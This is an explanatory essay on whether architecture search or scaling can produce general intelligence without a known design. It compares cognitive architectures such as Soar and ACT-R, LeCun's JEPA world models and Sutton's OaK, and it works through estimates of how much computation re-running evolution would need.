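# Can search and scale replace a known design for a general mind? Architecture search, large flexible models and the analogy with evolution

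## The question and the terms it needs

Search and scale are two proposed ways to produce a generally intelligent machine without first having a design for one. In search, a program tries many designs and keeps those that perform best. Scale means training one adaptable design with very large amounts of data and computation. The precedent cited for both is evolution, which produced human brains without a prior design.

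Engineers usually build from a plan. For a mind, that plan would be a blueprint, a design complete enough that someone who followed it would get a generally intelligent system. The nearest candidates are cognitive architectures such as Soar, which specify a mind's parts (memories, perception, goals, a planner) and how they interact. In *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) estimated that there were around three hundred such projects and examined 84 of them. They found persisting disagreements over research goals, structure, operation and application. Researchers had argued for thirty years, without settling the matter, over whether human thought works on symbols, neuron-like networks or a mixture. One of the three hundred architectures might still be right, but the rest of the field has not accepted any of them.

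The success of large language models has not given us a known design for a general mind. Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist at the University of California San Diego, holds that these models already have general intelligence, but also told the university, in an article by Erika Johnson, that "we do not understand why we were successful". So it matters whether a process that needs no known design can produce a mind that nobody yet knows how to design, and how far any existing process has worked without one.

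### How a neural network learns

Most of the machines in this debate are artificial neural networks. A network takes in numbers that stand for an image or a text, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes them through simple functions. It repeats this layer after layer until it produces an output. A loss is a single number that measures how wrong the output is. The usual way to reduce the loss is gradient descent. A program works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

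The smallest possible example has one weight, $w$, and gives the output $w \times x$. Let the input $x$ be 2, the right answer 6 and the starting weight 1. The output is 2, and the loss, here the squared error, is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the loss is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so increasing the weight slightly reduces the loss. With a step size, or learning rate, of 0.1, the new weight is 1 + 0.1 × 16 = 2.6. The output becomes 5.2 and the loss 0.64. A second step brings the weight to 2.92 and the loss below 0.03. Training a large language model repeats this procedure with billions of weights and a loss that measures how badly the model predicted the next piece of text.

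Nobody typed in the final weight. A person did choose the single multiplication, the squared error and the learning rate.

### Three things called "architecture"

Rosenbloom (2023), in *Thoughts on Architecture*, traces the word "architecture" from buildings to computers to minds and concludes that in each case it means a fixed framework that allows a space of variations. For example, the furniture in a house and the programs on a computer can change while the house and the computer stay the same. Discussions of AI use the word in three ways, which differ in what stays fixed.

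Rosenbloom describes a cognitive architecture as a hypothesis about the fixed structures and processes that together yield a mind, with knowledge and skills as the variable content. The builder of an architecture decides which parts the mind will have, such as a planner and a store of long-term memories.

A network architecture is the arrangement of a neural network's layers, connections and operations, set before training. Training then changes the weights. An architecture can be fully specified and still have no component for planning or for reasoning about other people.

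The third use refers to organisation inside the weights that training creates and nobody designed. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for it in six language models of 24 to 123 billion weights. They assembled 46 tasks in four domains (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning) that rely on separate networks in the human brain. For each task they compared pairs of nearly identical prompts with different correct continuations, and estimated which artificial neurons accounted for the difference. The most important 0.1% of neurons overlapped by 12.9% on average for two tasks in the same domain and by 3.0% for tasks in different domains. When the researchers disrupted the neurons most important for one task, accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks in its domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains.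 GPT-2, an old and weak model, separated language from the three kinds of reasoning but did not separate those from one another.

Training may not explain the whole pattern. Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, trained a much smaller model from scratch and took the same kind of measurement at every step. Before the first update, when the weights were still random, two closely related grammar tasks already shared important neurons at about 3.6 times the baseline rate. The overlap then grew in two sudden jumps. Some of the pattern therefore comes from the layout and the form of the tasks. However, this finding concerns variants of a single grammatical construction, and the model's physical-reasoning tasks showed no lasting grouping. It therefore leaves most of the four-way division unexplained.

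Planning is a sharper test, because designers of cognitive architectures usually build in a planner by hand. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku picks candidate rhyme words at the line break, before it writes the line that will end in one of them. Changing the internal signals for those words changed the ending. It is unclear how common this is. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in three other families of models, but found only one model, Gemma-3-27B, whose output depended on that information. Anthropic also concedes that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

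These three uses refer to different things in practice. A program that searches over network layouts is not searching over designs for a mind, and a network may plan even if its layout contains no planner.

### The outer loop and the inner loop

In the one-weight example, gradient descent adjusted the weight while the learning rate stayed fixed. Suppose a second program varies the learning rate. After one step from the same starting point, a rate of 0.01 leaves a loss of about 13.5, a rate of 0.1 leaves 0.64, and a rate of 0.3 overshoots and leaves about 31.4, so the program keeps 0.1. Gradient descent is the inner loop, the learning within one trial. The second program is the outer loop, which changes the design between trials. An outer loop can also change the number of layers, the connections or the learning rule, which is the procedure by which experience changes the weights.

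*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general form. Written out in two parts, it is:

$$\omega^{*}=\arg\min_{\omega}\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(\theta_i^{*}(\omega),D_i^{\text{test}}\big),\qquad \theta_i^{*}(\omega)=\arg\min_{\theta}\mathcal{L}_{\omega}\big(\theta,D_i^{\text{train}}\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\omega$ for the design choices, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss and $i$ for the task. The right-hand part is the inner loop, which finds the weights with the lowest loss on each task's training data for a given design. The left-hand part is the outer loop, which finds the design whose trained weights do best on data held back for testing. Search takes a lot of compute because each design the outer loop considers requires a complete run of the inner loop, or an estimate of how that run would end that takes less compute.

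The outer loop passes down an inductive bias, which is whatever a design makes easy or hard to learn before it has seen any data. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) describes a popular algorithm in which the outer loop tunes only the starting weights. If half of the tasks need a weight of 3 and half need a weight of 5, the best starting weight is 4, which solves none of the tasks but is close to the solution for all of them.

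The same work compares the outer loop to evolution and the inner loop to learning within a lifetime. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (Wang, 2020) distinguishes three levels. Evolution works across generations, a lifetime of experience teaches the general structure of many tasks, and fast adaptation handles a particular task, such as finding a restaurant in a new city. Evolution and learning both contribute to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. The tendency to form these cells is innate, but the map they form of any given place is learned.

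Learning also influences evolution. If individuals keep learning the same useful behaviour, natural selection favours those born closer to having it, and over generations the genome comes to supply part of what each animal once had to learn. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. According to *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021), it makes learning faster and more reliable, but also less flexible.

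### Two substitutes for a blueprint

Search automates the outer loop. In neural architecture search, for instance, a program proposes network layouts, scores them on performance, and proposes new ones. In the scale approach, people run the outer loop themselves. They choose one flexible model, with few built-in assumptions about its task, and rely on an enormous inner loop to train it.

Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, similarly distinguishes evolutionary algorithms, which work on a family of architectures, from ordinary machine learning, which works on a single architecture that people have typically designed by hand. Hannun looks for the starting point $S$ that minimizes $A(S)+T(S)$, where $A$ measures how much the designer's assumptions shrink the space of possible results and $T$ is the computing time needed to reach machine intelligence from $S$. Making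 fewer assumptions lowers the risk of accidentally ruling out the answer but leaves more space to explore. Nobody can compute this sum, since neither term has an agreed unit, but it is a useful reminder that a method can do without human design only by using more computation.

Architecture search and large flexible models both start from human design choices. A search can find only what its search space contains, and people write the rules that define that space. A flexible model also has a layout, which developed out of earlier research. Hannun points out that network designs and training methods persist and change through a lineage of research papers and software, which makes the research community a slow outer loop. A model's abilities may therefore depend a good deal on decades of human selection among designs, even when they seem to come entirely from data and scale.

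Search and scale can also be combined. A search may find a layout that people then train at scale, and a model trained at scale may propose candidates for a search.

### Possible, affordable, likely

Arguments about both substitutes often confuse three questions. One is whether a process without a blueprint can produce general intelligence. Human brains are strong evidence that evolution, at least, can. Another is whether running such a process is feasible. Hannun compares nearly four billion years of evolution with the few years in which a child becomes remarkably capable, a ratio of roughly a billion to one. This ratio compares years rather than operations, so it doesn't estimate the computation required, but it shows why a process that can produce general intelligence may still be infeasible to run.

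The remaining question is whether general intelligence will in fact arrive through search or scale, since even a practical method can lose to a better one. Flight evolved separately in insects, birds, bats and pterosaurs, yet engineers used aerodynamics to build aeroplanes without breeding them. The wheel is easy to design and has evolved perhaps once, in the rotating tail of bacteria. Human-like intelligence differs from both because it has evolved only once and nobody finds it easy to design. In 2021 Hannun considered it undetermined which route was easier, or even feasible. Five years later some researchers believe that scale has already succeeded, and whether they are right depends heavily on what "general intelligence" means.

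### What counts as general intelligence

A workable definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its cognitive abilities and its proficiency in them (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). *A Definition of AGI*, which proposes this definition, divides general intelligence into ten equally weighted abilities drawn from research on human intelligence tests, including reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, vision and speed. Physical skills do not count, and the standard is one educated person rather than the combined expertise of all educated people.

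*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a survey from some twenty years ago that had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence, and argues that the same system can pass or fail depending on which one is used.

A basic objection is that humans are a poor standard for generality. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that people specialise in the tasks that mattered for their survival and mistake this for generality because they cannot see their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, by their account, is good at chess only by human standards. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk reply that a brain is general in the same sense as a computer, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that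 real brains never have enough of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides can be right, since one describes an idealised brain and the other an actual one. The actual brain matters for the comparison with evolution, and a definition tied to human abilities requires only the kind of generality that evolution has already produced.

A harder dispute is whether intelligence lies in doing things or in learning to do them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises the view of the AI researcher François Chollet that benchmark scores measure skill, and that enough training data can produce skill without any general capacity to reason. This matters for scaling, which involves training on a great deal of data. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, judge by breadth and depth of performance and conclude that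 current language models qualify. In September 2026, after the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said much the same, without naming a definition or a test. By contrast, Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who took up the term AGI early, told Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that a truly intelligent system should not have to devour the entire internet.

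Whether a system counts as a fast learner depends on whether one measures only its adaptation within a task or also its training. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a test that places a system in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one request to the next, and on 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median human. These results show fast adaptation within a task, but Astra had already trained on far more text than any person could read. A critic who counts that training as part of the learning can accept the score and still call the system a slow learner. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns against treating a near-perfect result as proof of AGI.

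### Five questions for each case

Evolution, a layout search and a language model differ in almost every respect, so comparing them requires asking the same five questions about each. The first is what people fixed in advance, which shows how much of a design they supplied without saying so, through the layout, the search space or the choice of tasks. The second is what the process itself searched for or learned. This might be weights, a layout, a learning rule or an environment, and success with one does not carry over to the others. The third is what signal guided the process, since a loss on every example gives far more direction than survival or death once in a lifetime. The fourth is what resources the process used, including those used on candidates that failed. The fifth is what it produced, whether a better image classifier, a better learning rule, or something with the breadth of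 an educated adult.

In the one-weight network, a person fixed the multiplication, the squared error and the learning rate, and gradient descent found the weight. The error on a single example guided the search, which took two steps of arithmetic. The result was 2.92, and a perfect answer would have been 3.

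## Designed blueprints: Soar, ACT-R and LeCun's proposed architecture

Cognitive architectures are attempts to design a whole mind by hand, except for its particular knowledge. Soar and ACT-R are the oldest and most widely used. Soar's developers mainly want to build general AI agents, while ACT-R's mainly want to explain human behaviour.

### Soar: decisions, impasses and new rules

Work on Soar began in the early 1980s. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes its central hypothesis that one can capture how the mind functions at a level above neurons, mostly with symbols. Soar's working memory holds the current situation and goals. Its skills are if-then rules that propose, compare and carry out "operators", which are physical or mental actions such as turning a wheel or adding two numbers.

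The Soar project's manual uses a toy example in which three blocks, A, B and C, stand on a table and the goal is a tower with A on B on C. Soar begins each decision cycle by putting what it perceives into working memory. Every rule whose conditions hold then fires in parallel. Some rules draw inferences, such as that nothing is on top of block A. Others propose operators, which here are the six possible moves of one block onto another. Further rules add preferences among the proposals. When no more rules fire, a fixed procedure uses the preferences to select one operator. Application rules then carry it out, and Soar sends any commands to the motors.

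Suppose no rule ranks the six moves. The fixed procedure cannot choose, so Soar reaches an impasse. It creates a substate, a separate workspace for settling the choice, and runs the same decision cycle there. If the agent has rules for what each move does, it can simulate the results, which is how Soar plans without a planning module. Moving A onto B is a mistake, because A would have to come off before B could go onto C. Moving B onto C builds the lower part of the tower. The agent creates a preference for moving B onto C, which settles the original choice, and the substate disappears. If the agent reaches an impasse inside the substate too, Soar creates another below it.

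Soar then stores the answer by a process called chunking. It traces back from the new preference through the rules that produced it and collects the facts about the original situation that those rules relied on. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the preference becomes its action. Here the rule would be roughly "if the goal is A on B on C, C is on the table, B and C are clear, and moving B onto C is an option, prefer that move." When the same situation comes up again, the rule fires, so there is no impasse.

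Chunking turns slow reasoning into fast habit, but the agent could reason about future moves only because a programmer had already told it what each move does. The Soar manual states that the architecture can't solve any problem until someone adds such knowledge.

### ACT-R: modules, buffers and a formula for memory

ACT-R divides the mind into modules that work in parallel. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, by Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, describes modules for vision, hand movements, stored facts and the current goal, and links each one to regions of the brain. A module communicates with the rest of the system only through its buffer, which holds one item at a time, much as a person sees a whole scene but attends to one object in it. Central if-then rules read and change the buffers, and one rule fires per cycle of about 50 milliseconds. If several rules fit, ACT-R tends to select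 the one with the highest utility, which is the estimated chance of reaching the goal times the goal's value, minus the expected cost.

The part of ACT-R that researchers have used most successfully is its theory of memory. Each stored fact $i$ has an activation $A_i$, which determines how likely and how fast the system is to recall it:

$$A_i=\ln\Big(\sum_k t_k^{-d}\Big)+\sum_j W_jS_{ji}$$

In the first term, $t_k$ is the time since the $k$-th use of the fact and $d$ is the rate of forgetting, normally 0.5. Frequent and recent use both raise activation. The second term adds a boost from the present context, where $W_j$ is the attention on cue $j$ and $S_{ji}$ is the strength of the link from that cue to the fact. A cue linked to many facts raises the activation of each one less.

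Suppose a child used the fact that 8 + 4 = 12 4, 25 and 100 seconds ago. These uses contribute 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.8, and the logarithm of that sum is −0.22. The cues are the numbers 8 and 4, each with half of the attention. If each number appears in three stored facts, a typical setting gives a link strength of 2 − ln 3, or 0.90, so the context adds 0.90 and the activation is 0.68. With a recall threshold of zero and the usual amount of noise, the chance of recall is about 85%, and recall takes about 0.18 seconds. After an hour without further practice, activation drops to −2.10 and the chance of recall to about 0.5%.

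These predictions can fail, which makes ACT-R a scientific theory as well as software. Anderson and colleagues applied the formula to an experiment in which people practised for ten days at recognising sentences such as "A hippie was in the park". People were slower when a character or place appeared in more sentences, and they became faster with practice. The model's predicted times correlated with the actual times at 0.986.

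Other findings have forced changes. People remember better when practice sessions are further apart, but the formula above implies the opposite, since the earlier session has had longer to fade. *An Integrated Computational Framework for the Neurobiology of Memory* (Stocco, Rice and colleagues, 2023) describes how Pavlik and Anderson fixed this in 2005 by giving each use of a memory its own rate of forgetting, which is higher if the memory was still active at the time. Here people ran the outer loop by hand when they noticed the mismatch, thought of a remedy and rewrote the equation. Over four decades this process has produced a good theory of human memory, but a close fit to recognition times is no evidence that the design would be generally intelligent.

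### What the "standard model" agreed on

In *A Standard Model of the Mind* (2017), Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom argued that decades of separate work had converged on a shared model. They took the name "Standard Model" from particle physics, but researchers now usually call it the Common Model of Cognition. As Laird describes it in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), the model has modules for perception, motor control, working memory, procedural memory for skills, and declarative memory for facts and experiences. These modules run independently and exchange information almost entirely through working memory. Skills trigger one deliberate act at a time, about every 50 milliseconds in humans. Learning changes what the memories contain but never the modules or their connections. Language, planning and reflection have no modules of their own and arise from long sequences of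 these acts.

The agreement is real but narrow, since it grew out of similarities among Soar, ACT-R and a third architecture, Sigma, and its three authors came from those same projects. Bello and Bringsjord, in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, challenged the standard of evidence for the claimed convergence. Designs can become similar because they are right or because their designers drew on the same literature. *Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017) adds that the analogy with the Standard Model of physics fails, since psychology has no symmetry laws that would make such a model predictive and no settled level of detail at which to list the mind's parts. In USC ICT's *2017 Symposium*, the organisers of a meeting on the model expected it to omit important parts of the mind simply because researchers did not yet agree about them.

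Soar and ACT-R also still differ in the basic design of working memory. ACT-R restricts it to a fixed set of buffers, while Soar lets it grow without limit. The restriction makes ACT-R better at imitating human short-term memory, but complex agents are easier to build in Soar.

### Laird's own verdict

Laird graded Soar on fifteen capabilities that a human-like agent should have. He gave eight a "yes", including real-time action and reasoning about the past and future, and five a "partial", including language and learning from experience. The two he marked "no" were core and commonsense knowledge, and a sense of self. Soar has controlled more than twenty kinds of real robot, and some Soar agents have held tens of millions of rules, facts or memories while still reacting in real time.

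Laird then questions this scorecard, because most grades record only that some agent once showed the capability, not that it works across the tasks a general agent would meet. A stricter judge would change many of the "yes" grades to "partial". After forty years of work, Laird feels that essential elements are still missing, above all an agent's ability to bootstrap itself from a little innate knowledge to broad competence. The best example is Rosie, a Soar agent that learns games and household tasks from a human's instructions in restricted English but doesn't get very far without close guidance.

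### Should designers build the knowledge in?

If an agent cannot bootstrap itself, its designers might give it a better start. Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman made the best-known case for this in *Building machines that learn and think like people* (2017). In one of their examples, the Atari game Frostbite, a DeepMind network with about 924 hours of play scored less than a tenth as much as a human player with two hours of practice. Later versions closed most of the gap in score but still needed far more practice than the human.

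Lake and colleagues attributed the human advantage to knowledge that children have very early. Infants expect objects to persist and to move along continuous paths, and they treat other people as agents with goals. Children also explain events by their causes, build new concepts from old ones, and use earlier learning to learn faster. The researchers recommended building these ingredients into machines, but left open how much of them humans inherit and how much they learn in infancy.

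Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind replied in *Building machines that learn and think for themselves* (2017). They accepted the list of ingredients, including the need for internal models of the world, but objected to having people write those models. Engineers can describe the physics of falling blocks, but most of the real world has no ready-made formal description, so an agent that depends on one will be confined to simple domains. They wanted agents to build their own models, with as little hand engineering as possible.

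The dispute is therefore about whether designers or learning should supply the structure. Building in knowledge by hand reduces the data a system needs, but that knowledge may be wrong or too narrow. Learned knowledge can apply more widely but requires far more experience. Lake's later work strengthened the case for learning. In 2023 he and Baroni trained an ordinary neural network, with no added symbolic machinery, on a long stream of small language puzzles, and it learned to combine new words about as systematically as people do. However, they chose the puzzles, so some human design had moved from the network into its training.

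### LeCun's proposal: designed modules, learned contents

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, published a compromise in 2022. People would choose the modules, and training would fill nearly all of them. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes six, which are easiest to follow in a car that approaches a junction:

- The perception module estimates the present state of the world from the sensors, for example where the other cars are.
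- The world model fills in what the sensors miss and predicts several possible futures, including one in which another driver ignores a stop sign.
- The cost module reduces each future to a single number for discomfort. One part of it, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired and covers things like damage. The other part, the critic, learns to predict later discomfort. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes draws a somewhat similar line through the human brain.
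- The actor proposes sequences of actions and looks for the one with the lowest predicted cost.
- Short-term memory keeps track of actual and predicted states and their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand.

Every module in LeCun's proposed architecture must let gradients pass through it, so that gradient descent can adjust a plan as well as the weights. For example, a driving agent can calculate how the predicted discomfort would change if it braked slightly harder, then adjust the braking to reduce that discomfort.

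The world model is the centrepiece, and more than half of LeCun's paper is about it, according to *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*. LeCun's design for it is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network turns a stretch of video into an abstract summary, another does the same for the next stretch, and a predictor learns to predict the second summary from the first. Because the system never has to predict pixels, it can ignore details such as the movement of each leaf on a roadside tree. Prediction would be perfect but useless if every video got the same summary, so the training also has to reward informative summaries. LeCun wants to stack JEPAs so that upper levels predict "the cook is making crêpes" and lower ones predict the movements of the cook's hands.

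Meta has built part of LeCun's proposed architecture. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues trained a model of about a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video. They then trained a second component on less than 62 hours of robot recordings to predict the effects of an arm's movements. Given a picture of the desired result, the robot searched for movements whose predicted outcome came closest to it. In laboratories not included in the training data, it picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65%.

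This is good evidence for the world model and for planning with it. The rest of the blueprint was mostly absent. For the pick-and-place tasks, people supplied pictures of intermediate steps, such as the arm holding the cup. LeCun's hierarchy is supposed to find these subgoals itself. The cost function was the distance from the goal picture, with no drives and no trained critic. The results were also sensitive to the camera's position.

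Later work has improved the same component. *LeJEPA* (2025), by Balestriero and LeCun, replaced several tricks for preventing useless summaries with one mathematical condition on how the summaries spread out. V-JEPA 2.1, which followed in March 2026, raised a real robot's success rate at grasping by 20 percentage points. By then LeCun had left Meta and co-founded AMI Labs, short for Advanced Machine Intelligence, which raised about a billion dollars that month to develop world models. None of the results above settles the questions that Meta AI listed as open in 2022: how to train the critic, how to build and train the configurator, and how to use the short-term memory.

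### OaK: designing only the learner

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from reward), would remove more of the design. His "bitter lesson" is that general methods that exploit growing computation beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. His OaK architecture, short for "options and knowledge", therefore starts with no knowledge of any particular world. In a lecture reported by The Tech (2026), Sutton argued that a mind that has to cope with a complex world must become more complex as it runs, so its designers can't prepare all of its abstractions in advance.

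Uzwyshyn describes the five steps that OaK repeats to produce abstractions. A robot in an unfamiliar house, for example, first constructs a feature from its experience, perhaps "a door is within reach". It then sets itself the subtask of bringing that feature about. Through practice it learns an option, which is a way of behaving together with a condition for stopping. Next it learns a model of where the option leads and what reward comes on the way. Finally, it plans with whole options, such as "get to the door", instead of single actions. What it learns provides material for new features.

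NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a 2025 lecture by Sutton, adds that every component keeps learning and that every weight has its own learning rate, which the agent tunes as it learns. OaK therefore moves part of the outer loop into the agent's lifetime. People still fix the five steps, the form of an option and the source of reward, so OaK is also a design, but for a learner rather than a mind with its contents built in.

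OaK's weak point is the learning itself. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way* reports Sutton's complaint that in current networks new information overwrites old and the networks gradually lose the ability to learn. OaK needs networks without these faults before its cycle can run for long. Sutton has founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed, to build OaK agents. The long-term goal, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Outsiders do not yet have any performance to judge against that goal.

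### Why none of them is the blueprint

Soar and ACT-R are complete enough to run, but people have to supply much of the knowledge that makes them useful. LeCun explains where that knowledge would come from in his architecture, but leaves several modules undefined. OaK specifies a process, but its main component, reliable lifelong learning, doesn't exist yet.

The evidence also gives researchers little reason to unite behind one design. ACT-R's best results are fits to human behaviour, Soar's are working agents for particular tasks, and V-JEPA 2's are robot trials. No common test has compared them, so one design's success is little evidence against the others. Language models acquired broad language skills and much everyday knowledge without a cognitive design of this kind. Laird graded Soar "partial" and "no" in these areas. Advocates of designed structure can no longer cite those abilities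 as proof that it is necessary, though it might still be necessary for something else.

### Scaffolds around language models

Designed parts have returned in language agents, which are language models inside a scaffold of ordinary software that stores memories, calls tools, tracks plans and retries after errors. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, compared ten older architectures with eight general frameworks for such agents and 42 more specialised systems. For each mechanism they asked what information it uses, what triggers it and whether experience changes it later, and they gave little weight to whether a system merely had a component called "memory" or "reflection".

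Fan and Lan found that modern agents have reproduced much of the older machinery, often because engineers who needed an agent to remember its work or recover from a failure arrived at similar solutions independently. This suggests that some of the old designs met real needs. The match is weakest where several mechanisms have to work together. They found five such combinations missing. One is Soar's handling of impasses, which opens a separate workspace for each kind of failure and turns each solution into a lasting rule. Another links a memory's activation to its speed of recall and to the choice of action, as ACT-R does. Fan and Lan had no independent second coder, and they do not claim that adding the missing combinations would make agents better.

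Some researchers combine the two traditions directly. In *CogRec* (2025), a recommendation system, Soar controls the process and queries a language model when it reaches an impasse. Chunking then stores the answer as a permanent rule, so Soar doesn't need to query the model again in the same situation. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models to write Soar's rules from descriptions in ordinary language. Both address Soar's long-standing dependence on people for knowledge, but a wrong answer from the model could also become a permanent rule.

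Scaffolds can matter a great deal. GPT-6 Astra's jump to a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, came from a change to the scaffold, not to the model's weights. In that sense designed architecture has partly returned, especially for memory and control, but the division of labour is different. In Soar, designed procedures select every action, using knowledge held largely in rules that people can read. In a language agent, the trained network interprets the task, proposes the plan and evaluates the result, while the scaffold mostly controls the network's input and when it runs. A scaffold would come close to being a blueprint if it produced general competence even with a weak model such as GPT-2 inside, but nobody expects that.

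## Biological evolution: what the existence proof shows and what it cost

The human mind evolved without anyone fixing its layout or setting a goal. Natural selection searched over genomes, and its only signal was which organisms survived and reproduced. How much this should encourage engineers depends on how much computation evolution used and how much luck was involved.

### The argument from Moravec and Chalmers

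In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, the roboticist Moravec (1976) argued that evolution and engineering work in essentially the same way. Both try many possibilities, keep the best and combine successes, with limited time and resources. He thought that if something exists in nature, designing an equally good one can't be impossibly difficult, and that animals had shown intelligence was possible just as birds had shown flight was.

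Moravec thought machines mainly lacked computing power. He compared human vision with a standard research computer and concluded that machines were about a million times too slow, a gap he thought could close in ten years. A critic replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that the ideas of the time might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. The existence of brains shows that some combination of hardware and organisation works, but it does not settle whether engineers lack the hardware or the organisation.

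Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduces the argument to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do that, people can probably do it too within centuries. People should be able to work much faster than evolution because they can plan ahead. Chalmers tightens the first premise to say that evolution did this "mechanically and nonmiraculously", which rules out supernatural help and extraordinary luck. A critic can still deny the premise by arguing that the luck was extraordinary.

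The second premise compares evolution with human problem-solvers. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, notes that evolution has huge populations and many generations, while people have theory and planning but less time and fewer attempts. Fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission were much easier for people than for evolution. Shulman therefore treats evolution's success as an upper limit on how difficult a problem can be. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, an imagined sceptic argues that birds took billions of generations, so engineers might have to breed flying machines too. Engineers built aeroplanes without doing so, but nobody has a theory of intelligence comparable to aerodynamics.

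### Two versions, premise by premise

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two arguments that begin with the same premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes. Roughly, human-level intelligence develops on most planets that have life.

The argument from problem difficulty continues with two premises about engineers, who may use any method they like:

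3. If human intelligence is non-hard for evolution, then human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably achieve it before too long.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms replaces premises 3 and 4 with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat all the relevant selection in our evolutionary past on a human timescale. If so, engineers could evolve a mind without understanding how it works.

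Shulman and Bostrom accept premise 1 and are willing to grant premise 4. Premise 3 needs support from outside biology, because the history of life is no evidence of how skilled AI researchers are. Too much confidence in those researchers would also make the argument pointless, since sufficiently clever engineers could solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution. The premise about hardware is partly a matter of arithmetic. Premise 2, which both arguments need, depends on how much luck was involved in evolution.

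### The cost of running evolution again

Hannun's ratio of a billion to one is based on years, but estimating computation requires counting operations. Shulman and Bostrom count only nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. They leave out most of what evolution did, because engineers who have electricity don't need to reinvent the chemistry that powers cells.

About $10^{19}$ insects are alive at any time. Shulman and Bostrom give each of them the $10^5$ neurons of a fruit fly, which is deliberately generous, since most small insects may have only a few thousand. This makes $10^{24}$ neurons, and another factor of ten for all other animals brings the total to $10^{25}$. To fit a billion years into one, a simulation has to run a billion times faster than life. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP for each second of the neuron's activity, so the computer needs

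$$10^{25}\ \text{neurons}\times 10^{9}\ \text{(speed-up)}\times 10^{3}\ \text{FLOP/s per neuron}=10^{37}\ \text{FLOP/s}.$$

A model with realistic electrical behaviour needs 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, which raises the answer to about $10^{40}$. Still more detailed models raise it by another three or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), to at most $10^{44}$, the top of Shulman and Bostrom's published range. Models that treat groups of neurons as single units need 1 to 10 FLOP/s per neuron, two or three orders of magnitude less than the simple neuron, so the low end should be $10^{34}$ FLOP/s.

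Shulman and Bostrom give the low end as $10^{31}$ FLOP/s, which does not follow from their own inputs. It would allow each neuron only one operation every 17 minutes. The correct figure is a thousand times higher, about $10^{34}$, but their conclusion still holds. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed $10^{16}$ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster every 6.7 years. At that pace, machines would reach about $10^{31}$ FLOP/s in a century and the corrected low end twenty years later.

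These figures are all rates per second. A year has about $3\times10^{7}$ seconds, so the version with simple neurons would use about $3\times10^{44}$ FLOP in total.

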